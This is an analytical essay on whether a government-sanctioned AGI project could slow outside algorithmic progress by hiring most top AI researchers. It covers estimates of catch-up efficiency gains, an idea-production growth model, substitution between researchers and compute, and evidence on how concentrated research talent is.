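# Whether hiring most top AI researchers into one project would slow algorithmic progress elsewhere

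## The argument and its premises

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would put all development of the most capable systems into one project that governments permit and support, and would limit such work everywhere else. This project, national or international, would hold most of the world's compute (computing power, measured in AI chips or in the arithmetic operations they perform). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, and found that training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. A project with far more chips than anyone else should therefore stay well ahead.

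But the lead shrinks, because outsiders need less compute each year to reach any given capability as researchers find better training methods and data. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if this trend continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through its chips would probably stop being feasible. Barnett also rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which makes sense, since nobody can unpublish a training method.

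Perhaps not very many people make these discoveries. So besides holding the chips, the project might protect its lead by employing most of the best researchers. Everyone doing AI research elsewhere (the outside researchers) would carry on without them, and the compute that outsiders need would fall more slowly. How much time the project could gain this way depends first of all on how fast outside progress is today.

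### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress here means improvements in training methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. For example, if reaching some test score took 10²⁵ operations with last year's methods and takes 10²⁴ with this year's, progress was tenfold.

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things that are often confused. Frontier progress is how much further better methods let the best-equipped developer go with the compute it has. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, and it is the kind that matters to an outsider chasing the project. The two can look very different in the same data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field made compute go 7.5 times further between 2023 and late 2024. At the frontier, that gain is small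 compared with the roughly 5,000-fold growth in the compute behind the top model. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The best-known estimate of past algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) later used a different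 method and estimated a similar rate, about 3.5x a year.

Ho has since raised the estimate. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho guessed at around 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and warned that the guess could change from day to day. The figure counts all training compute, including the later phases that turn a raw model into a useful one.

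The highest well-known estimate is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average using weights Scher set by judgement was about 60x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

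Turning a rate into a waiting time takes one line of arithmetic. If the compute requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, and an outsider has 1/*G* of the compute that a capability needs now, the wait is log *G* divided by log *r*, in years. For an outsider with one hundredth of what is needed:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 4.2 years |
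| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, recent | about 10x | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 1.1 years |

The ratio of 1/100 is made up but plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, which designed the agreement, thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would probably be split among many holders, which would lower the ratio for any one of them. But the training run that outsiders want to match would not use every chip in the world either, which would raise it, so the true ratio could be above or below 1/100.

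The calculation also holds the outsider's chips and the target fixed. In reality the project would keep advancing, so an outsider who caught up to the target after two years would reach a level the project had already passed. That is little comfort to someone worried about a particular dangerous capability, because the capability is dangerous even if the outsider who has it is behind the project.

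### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the spread between 3x and 60x arises because the estimates cover different years and phases of training. Much of it comes from thin data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests stop being useful once models reach the top scores, so a fitted line may rest on a handful of models. Ho's Epoch AI essay notes that one capability level in Scher's data gives an implausible rate of 30,000x a year. The statistical models also have problems. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any moment, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this false assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

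Some of the measured gains come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. This can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example in the same essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute budget. The saving is counted as algorithmic progress because the usual method includes only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train the teacher.

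Other gains come from scale-dependent innovations, which are methods whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used in training. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the standard example. In experiments that Ho discusses, its advantage over the older LSTM design was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at only thirty times as many. If training runs grow every year, an old invention like this keeps adding to measured progress even if no one invents anything new.

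*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, takes this furthest. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct way of sizing it, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total perhaps 10x, or about 30% a year. It attributes the rest to better data, distillation and engineering that has a ceiling. As a check, it notes that a recent small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, from 2019, at about 1/600 of the training cost. Cheaper hardware explains perhaps 6x of that, which leaves 100x for algorithms, engineering and data together. That is the hundredfold gap in the table, and closing it took seven years. This is useful evidence that catching up would be slow, but it would be a mistake to treat seven years as the forecast, because the breakdown is openly a guess and rivals were never trying hard to reproduce GPT-2 cheaply.

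(All of these rates concern training. The price of *using* a model of fixed quality falls on a separate schedule: by 13x a year since 2023 according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, attributed around 3x a year to better algorithms after removing hardware and competition. Those numbers bear on who can afford to run a capable model, much less on who can build one.)

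For groups outside a sanctioned project, both distillation and scale-dependence point towards the slower estimates. They can distil only from models whose outputs they can get. If the project keeps its best model private, they can't distil from it, whereas Scher's data come from years when distillation was widely available. Groups with few chips also gain less from scale-dependent methods than the headline rates imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains on 10²⁵ operations one year and 3×10²⁵ the next, and finds that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3x. If the new methods are used at the old scale, the old methods need only 2.5×10²⁵ to match them, so the gain is 2.5x. Davidson thinks the correction is small for companies that measure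 progress every few months. It should be larger for a group with a hundredth of the project's compute.

This could change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting compute limit might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. An estimate of 60x for outsiders without access to the project's models is hard to believe, and even 10x may be too high. 10x is a better central estimate than 3x only because the 3x estimate leaves out so much of what training now involves.

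### The kind of project in question

William MacAskill gives the most concrete recent design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes.

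Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, along with checks that the model could not automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The project would contract one or more companies (the examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) to build its models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Non-member countries that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and restricted access to the models, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill describes the proposal as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. But proposals for international projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside them, according to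 the overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

The monopoly in MacAskill's plan comes from the training limit, bigger training runs, the chip supply and the trade terms, rather than from slowing outsiders down by hiring their best colleagues. The plan treats recruitment as a reason for the United States to join. An international project would find it easier to recruit the best American researchers, who might be reluctant to work for a purely national one, and it could also draw on talent from other countries. Working through existing companies would also bring many leading researchers into the project from the first day, whether or not anyone intended this to slow progress elsewhere.

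The plan allows for algorithmic progress by letting the project change the 10²⁷ limit as methods improve. If algorithms became 10x more efficient each year, the project would have to keep lowering the limit, because a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips to enforce the limit.

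MacAskill says a monopoly would be useful partly because it could slow down at dangerous moments, and that being able to pause even "for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable". By that standard, hiring would not have to slow outside progress very much. If outside progress ran at four-fifths of its normal speed, the two-year wait in the table would become two and a half years. The same slowdown would add only about three months at 60x a year, and about a year at 3x.

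### The argument, premise by premise

Barnett makes the nearest published claim to the one at issue, that relatively few researchers can currently advance the frontier in a meaningful way. Barnett uses it to argue that a government that gathered these researchers into a secret programme would have trouble keeping other governments from noticing. It takes several more steps to conclude that hiring them would slow progress elsewhere.

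The slowing effect is the reduction in outside algorithmic progress caused by the project employing top researchers, with laws and the distribution of chips held fixed. Chip controls mainly set the size of the gap, *G* in the formula, but they also affect the rate of progress because researchers need chips to test ideas. Research bans aim to reduce the rate directly, as does hiring. Barnett's preferred regime would restrict work that raises general AI capabilities, and one way to enforce that would be to track researchers and interview them regularly. If a ban worked perfectly, hiring would add nothing, because there would be no outside progress left to slow. Hiring matters where research stays legal or where the ban does not reach. MacAskill's Forethought plan leaves plenty of research legal, since it limits large training runs but not the study of better methods below the size limit.

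The argument then goes like this:

1. Outside progress needs skilled people. If it came mostly from bigger training runs, or if the same ideas turned up on schedule no matter who was looking, losing researchers would change little.
2. A small number of people contribute most of it. What counts is their quality-weighted share, in which each researcher counts by how much they contribute and not as one head.
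3. Others cannot soon replace them. A student who could fill a missing expert's place in five years does not help an outsider in a two-year race.
4. One project can hire most of these people, and keep them, including those who live in rival countries or dislike the whole idea.
5. What they find stays inside. Otherwise the project, with its better-paid staff and enormous supply of chips, would be doing the outsiders' research for them.
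6. AI systems do not fill the gap. Outsiders with good enough models might not need the missing people at all.

Most of these premises are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that top researchers account for 60% of all human research effort, that the project hires 70% of them, and that newcomers replace half of the lost effort. Research effort outside the project then falls by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21% of the original total, even though each assumption sounds fairly generous to the argument. Leaks from the project and help from AI systems would reduce the loss further. Progress could also slow by less than effort falls, because the researchers who remain outside would have fewer rivals for the same ideas and chips.

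## How far progress slows when research effort falls

Losing 21% of research effort might slow progress by more or less than 21%, and the slowdown might not last. Estimating how much time the project would gain requires a model of how research effort leads to discoveries. The usual model is one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI, as do many forecasts of how AI might speed up its own development.

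### The model

How fast algorithms improve depends on how much effort goes into research and on how much people have already discovered:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and the symbols mean the following:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, reaching a given capability takes half as much compute.
- *R* is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and experiments.
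- λ (lambda) describes how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the speed.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency the same effort produces progress at half the old rate.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. It drops out of the results below.

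Most people expect λ to be below 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. Doubling every input to production always lets you make the same goods twice, but if two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Some research also has to happen in order, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next.

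Progress speeds up as research effort grows and slows down as new ideas get harder to find. These effects cancel out, keeping the rate of progress steady, when efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort.

### What happens after a cut

Suppose the project hires enough people to reduce outside research effort to a fraction *f* of what it was. Outsiders still have the existing methods, so *A* is unchanged at first and only *R* falls. The growth rate therefore falls to *f*^λ times its old value. If λ is 0.5 and outsiders lose 80% of their effort, they keep 45% of their growth rate, so efficiency that used to triple every year now grows 1.6-fold. If they lose 21% of their effort, they keep 89% of their growth rate.

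What happens next depends on whether the effort grows back. If it regrows at its old rate *g*, outsiders end up behind schedule by a fixed amount of time:

delay → ln(1/*f*) / *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *g* is 0.69 for effort that doubles every year. The formula comes from multiplying both sides of the model by *A*^β, which shows that *A*^β rises each year by an amount proportional to *R*^λ. *A*^β therefore works like a running total of past effort. When effort has grown exponentially for a while, most of that total is recent, so it is roughly proportional to the current *R*^λ. The efficiency outsiders have reached therefore depends on their current level of effort. If their effort is cut to a fraction *f*, they reach each level of efficiency later, and the delay is the time their effort takes to grow by a factor of 1/*f*.

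If effort doubles every year, losing half of it delays outsiders by at most one year, losing 80% by at most 2.3 years, and losing 21% by about four months. Because λ does not appear in the formula, it doesn't change the final delay, only how quickly the delay builds up.

### A worked example

These numbers are only illustrative. Before the project starts hiring, outside effort doubles and efficiency triples every year. With λ at 0.5, steady growth requires β to be 0.32. As in the earlier table of waiting times, outsiders need a 100-fold gain in efficiency, which takes 4.2 years if nothing changes.

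For a community that falls to a fraction *f* and then regrows at the old rate, the model gives

*A*^β = 1 + *f*^λ × (e^(λ*gt*) − 1)

where *t* is the time in years, e is the base of natural logarithms, and *A* starts at 1. A 100-fold gain means that *A*^β has to rise from 1 to 4.27. With *f* at 0.2, this takes 6.1 years. If effort stops growing, the sum is simpler. At today's level of effort *A*^β rises by 0.347 a year, so a rise of 3.27 takes 9.4 years. At a fifth of today's effort it rises by 0.155 a year, and the wait is 21 years.

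The table adds a case in which outside effort regrows at half its old pace. It also shows what happens if λ is 1, or if efficiency before the cut was growing 10x a year, Ho's best guess for recent progress.

| Outside research effort | Years to a 100-fold gain (3x a year, λ = 0.5) | Same, with λ = 1 | Same, with 10x a year and λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
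| Falls to 20%, then doubles every year | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Falls to 20%, then doubles every two years | 8.9 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Stays at today's level | 9.4 | 25 | 2.9 |
| Falls to 20% and stays there | 21 | 125 | 6.5 |

In the first column, removing 80% of outside effort and then letting the rest regrow adds 1.9 years. Freezing outside effort at its current level, without hiring anyone, adds 5.3 years. Doing both adds 17 years. So over a race of several years, the first round of hiring matters less than whether the outside community can rebuild. In a short race, the initial cut can matter more. At 10x a year, the cut adds 1.4 years and the freeze only 0.9, because the effect of a freeze starts at zero and builds over time.

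The 1.9-year estimate may be too high. It assumes that the outside community regrows in proportion to its remaining size, as it might if experienced researchers train most of the newcomers. If instead as many newcomers arrive each year as would have without the project, and they are just as good, the outside community lacks only the people the project originally hired. In a field that doubles every year, that loss soon becomes relatively small. The delay then shrinks from 1.9 years to under three months (or from 1.4 years to about four months at 10x a year). For a longer delay, the project would have to keep hiring from every new cohort, or something else would have to keep newcomers out.

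The forecasts depend heavily on λ if the research community stays frozen, but barely at all if it regrows. Historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a higher λ means a higher β, and ideas then get harder to find much faster than a frozen community can find them. The resulting 125 years is not a credible forecast, but it is a useful warning about how much the bottom row depends on λ. At λ = 0.4, the 21 years become 15.

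### How well anyone knows λ and β

λ is hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.32 would produce the same history as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.63. The histories would differ only if effort changed abruptly, as it would if the project went ahead.

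λ and β are especially hard to estimate separately from data on productivity in the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely that the 67 yearly observations were worth only about three for this purpose. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. This is weak evidence that researchers don't matter, because the measure of research effort was crude. But it means the best-known economic data give little support to the first premise of the hiring argument, that progress needs skilled people.

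Their best case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers log every test they run. Because the amount of testing rose and fell, Erdil and colleagues could estimate the exponents separately, at about 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Two things make it hard to apply these numbers to AI. Effort was measured in tests per day, which is closer to experimental compute (compute spent on trying out research ideas) than to the number of people. And the usual shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other would have given a λ/β of 2.4 for Stockfish, when the careful estimate was 0.83.

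Nearly all the estimates for language models use the shortcut. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort and efficiency both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used figures from OpenAI, where staff grew about 2.3x a year and compute spending grew 3.7x. If efficiency tripled each year, the ratio is just under 1.

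Modellers choose λ by judgement to split the ratio into two numbers. The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses 0.4 and calculates β from that. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence about λ.

| Source | λ | λ/β | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.83 | Fitted to test counts and playing strength |
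| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Number of authors and one average rate of progress |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | none given | about 1 | Growth rates across AI companies |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | none given | just under 1 | Growth rates at one company |
| *GATE* | 0.4 | 1.25 | λ assumed, ratio from earlier estimates |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | 2.4, on a broader measure of progress | λ guessed, ratio adjusted from computer vision |

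The delay formula depends on the growth rate *g*, which people can measure at least roughly. But the published growth rates describe companies at the frontier, and the people left outside a sanctioned project might be more like academia. Ho and Whitfill think that researchers and compute both grow more slowly in academia. Slower growth would help the project by making the delay longer. Losing 80% of their research effort would delay outsiders by at most 1.5 years if that effort triples annually, but by up to four years if it grows by half each year.

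Ho and Whitfill also point out that a count of researchers in one specialty misses ideas that come from other specialties. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network and owe a lot to earlier work on computer vision. A project that hired every language-model expert would still leave out researchers in other specialties who produce such ideas.

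λ may also not be constant. Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much effort a field can divide up and coordinate, and that effort beyond the limit is wasted. If AI research were already past this limit, the first departures would not slow progress elsewhere. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter constraint, in which case a cut would slow progress immediately. He suggests an experiment that could help settle this, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. For now, the f^λ result has the right general shape, but the value of λ is mostly a guess.

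### People and chips

So far *R* has been a single quantity, but researchers also need compute for experiments. A sanctioned project would deprive outsiders of both researchers and compute. How much the loss of researchers matters depends on how well the two can substitute for each other.

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Researchers and computing power are both to some extent. A thoughtful researcher can design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one, or see that an idea is hopeless without running anything. But someone eventually has to test a promising idea on a big model, however much thought has gone into it.

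The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily a company can replace staff with chips. Roughly, it is the percentage by which the company raises its ratio of chips to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using wages, headcounts and chip rental prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell steeply over this period while wages rose. If companies responded by shifting their research budgets heavily towards chips, that would suggest that chips can do some of the work of people. The paper's estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes people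 and compute strong substitutes.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. An experiment at close to full size takes more compute as flagship models grow, so a company can own far more chips than before and still be unable to run more such experiments. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes people and experiments almost perfect complements.

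So the same data support opposite conclusions, and they can't show which version is right. The worst problem is that companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research spending on compute was a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This means that in the second version the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, although its changes are what the estimate needs. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. (A later Epoch AI estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so even the one observed ratio is in doubt.)

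The first version's result also depends on how chip prices are calculated. A different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make chips and staff complements rather than substitutes. A more basic problem for the hiring question is that the study treats all staff as interchangeable. A company may be able to replace fifty average engineers with more chips, but not the person who knows which experiments are worth running.

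### Separating lost people from lost chips

Research budgets provide another way to estimate the effect of losing researchers. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, each input's share indicates how much a small change in that input would affect progress. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds and labour's at one-third. Davidson and Houlden assume half each. Both estimates are uncertain, and they apply better to small changes than to the loss of most of a workforce.

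Still, the shares change the worked example a lot. With σ at 1 and labour's share at a third, losing 80% of the staff cuts research effort by 42%, because the remaining researchers still have all the chips. The wait for a 100-fold gain then rises from 4.2 years to 4.8, compared with 6.1 in the simpler model.

If outsiders lose chips at the same time, some of the slowdown would have happened without the hiring. The effect of hiring is therefore the difference between outsiders who have lost only chips and outsiders who have lost both chips and their best people. The next table compares the two for a hypothetical case in which staff fall to 20% of their old level and chips to 10%, with λ at 0.5 and compute's share at two-thirds. It gives the speed of outside progress just after the change, as a percentage of the old speed.

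| | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | In between (σ = 1) | Perfect complements (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff fall | 83% | 76% | 45% |
| Only chips fall | 56% | 46% | 32% |
| Both fall | 36% | 35% | 32% |

When both inputs fall, progress drops to about a third of its old speed whatever σ is. Hiring accounts for the difference between the bottom two rows, which is 20 percentage points if the inputs are substitutes, 11 in the middle case, and zero if they are perfect complements. In the last case, the outsiders already have more researchers than their chips can support, so losing some doesn't slow them. Hiring is therefore more valuable against a country or company that has kept plenty of chips.

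Suppose, in the middle case, that governments freeze the outsiders' chips at today's number while their staff keeps doubling. The wait for a 100-fold gain rises from 4.2 years to 6.4 without any hiring by the project. If the project also takes 80% of the outsiders' staff, which then regrows at the old rate, the wait becomes 7.7 years. Hiring therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 3.5 extra years. That is about twice the delay it causes when the outsiders' number of chips keeps growing, because outsiders who can't add chips have only new staff to rely on.

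Davidson and Houlden cite interviews conducted for AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, in which researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The middle case above implies a larger slowdown of 54%. If the researchers are right, compute matters somewhat less than the budget shares suggest, and people probably matter more. But the researchers were guessing, and most had never been in that situation.

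A thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, isolates the effect of people more cleanly. They imagine an AI lab with far fewer researchers and less time than a real one, but the same total compute, and ask how much less algorithmic progress it would make. They are interested in the reverse case, where AI adds a huge number of researchers, but the thought experiment also suits the question of hiring well because it removes people and leaves compute unchanged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers a similar question, which is how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Asking about half the staff would be even more useful here.

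The size of the AI model that outsiders want to train also matters. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, progress depends on how many experiments a group can run at close to the scale of its final training run. A group that hopes to reach a dangerous capability with a small run only needs small experiments, so it could lose most of its chips and still test its ideas properly. It would then be short of people rather than chips, and hiring would hurt it more. However, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Outsiders with few chips would struggle to discover those improvements regardless of who worked for them.

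## How much progress comes from a small number of researchers

The examples so far assumed that outsiders would lose 21% or 80% of their research effort. The number of people the project would have to hire to cause such a loss depends on how unevenly researchers contribute. Hiring 1,000 of 20,000 researchers would remove about 5% of the effort if everyone contributed about the same, which would barely affect outsiders' progress. But it would remove most of the effort, and seriously slow outsiders, if those 1,000 did most of the useful work.

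### Who counts as a top researcher

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few published head counts, putting the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. The paper proposes a treaty that would prohibit some AI research, and Scher and colleagues wanted to know whether governments could keep track of the researchers. They counted the authors named on the reports that companies publish with their models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 for each of three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2). These add up to 2,708, which they raised to 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list.

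This method is rough because an author list can include engineers who never choose a research direction, and can leave out researchers who were already busy with the next model. Some of the lists are also old. Gemini 1.5 came out in early 2024, and AI companies have grown a lot since then.

Scher and colleagues add that many people believe a much smaller group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", is critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later ran an AI lab at Amazon. He put the number of people to trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at under 150. That is one person's opinion on a narrow question. Many people who would not be chosen to run a billion-dollar project could still find a better training method.

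At the high end, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of them are students or work on something other than language models, though ideas sometimes cross over from other specialties. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development at thousands to tens of thousands, and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. This range draws on the 2025 counts, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

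All of these counts miss capable people who work elsewhere. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched the online résumés of staff at 403 consultancies, which together employ about 3.3 million people. They estimated that roughly 1,100 of them have strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% interval from about 250 to 3,200. They also gave eight firms a three-day research task, and three scored above 90%. But even the very competent firms preferred to have a senior researcher from outside set the work's goals and direction. This suggests that people who can carry out AI research are a good deal more common than people who can direct it.

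The number of "top researchers" could be 150 or 70,000, depending on the skills required to count as one. A head count is only useful with an estimate of how much each person contributes.

### Papers and citations

Under Lotka's law, a pattern the statistician Alfred Lotka noticed in 1926, the number of authors with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three, and one has ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the law implies that the top 5% of authors have about 43% of all authorships, or roughly 14 times as many per person as the other 95%.

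The law still fits parts of computer science. *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) reports a close match among German researchers in information retrieval, the science behind search engines. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) describes a similar pattern at several computing conferences, where a small group of authors publishes very often.

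Lotka's law is about the number of papers researchers publish, so a forgettable paper counts as much as the Transformer paper. Citation counts partly correct for this, and they are even more unequal. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar to compare scientists at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge. About 10% of a university's scientists received 65% of its citations, while the less-cited half received 3%. On average, scientists in the top tenth had about 17 times as many citations as the rest. But these figures combine all academic fields, and some fields cite more than others, so the gap within AI could be smaller.

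The data on AI itself mostly compare papers, not people. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. At ICLR, the conference with the most citations per paper, the mean was 230 citations and the median was 35. Every conference had a Gini coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (every paper has the same number of citations) to 1 (one paper has them all). For individual authors, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives a median h-index of about 10 across five subfields, meaning that a typical researcher has about ten papers with at least ten citations each. Only a few researchers reach 50.

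Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how much each researcher contributes. Every author gets full credit for a paper's citations, including a lab head who may have done little of the work. Companies also keep much of their best research secret, so the people a project would most like to hire may have published little in recent years.

Citations also depend on which topics are popular. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers and found that the Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after the Transformer appeared in 2017. It seems unlikely that researchers' abilities became that much more unequal in a few years. A better explanation is that more researchers started working on the same topics and citing the same papers.

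The biggest problem is that the most important researchers are easier to identify in hindsight. If two innovations explain most of the measured gains in efficiency, then a handful of people look responsible for nearly everything. The Transformer paper, for example, had eight authors. But the project would have to hire the people behind the next such paper before they write it, and Lu and colleagues say that neither citation patterns nor peer review reliably shows which line of research will start the next wave. Some of the inequality in past results is also due to luck, which the project can't predict when hiring.

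### What pay shows

AI companies pay as if a few researchers matter far more than the rest. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a superstar at a leading company, where most researchers earn about $1 million. If pay were proportional to contribution, one superstar would contribute as much as about 30 colleagues or 600 postdocs.

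The essay argues that pay gaps this large would appear even if superstars were only slightly better than everyone else. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and employers can't make up for lower quality by hiring more people. Plumbers don't meet the first condition, because they can fix only one sink at a time. AI researchers meet it easily, since almost a billion people use ChatGPT and a single improvement can reach all of them.

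To explain the second condition, Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough chips for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar can get insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person gets the same two insights. The lab will therefore pay a great deal for the superstar, even though the superstar is only 1.5 times as productive.

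If a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments, a researcher who makes that spending 3% more productive is worth about $30 million a year to it. That researcher could earn hundreds of times as much as a postdoc without being nearly that much better.

A 100-fold gap in pay between researchers is weak evidence of a 100-fold gap in contribution, because other things also raise pay. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may also bid far more than the research is worth to anyone else, and Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI.

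In the ten-experiments example, researchers' contributions also don't simply add up. A lab that loses its only superstar goes from three insights to two, and no number of very good researchers can replace that lost third of its progress. But a lab that has two superstars and loses one may lose nothing, because both would have learned from the same three experiments.

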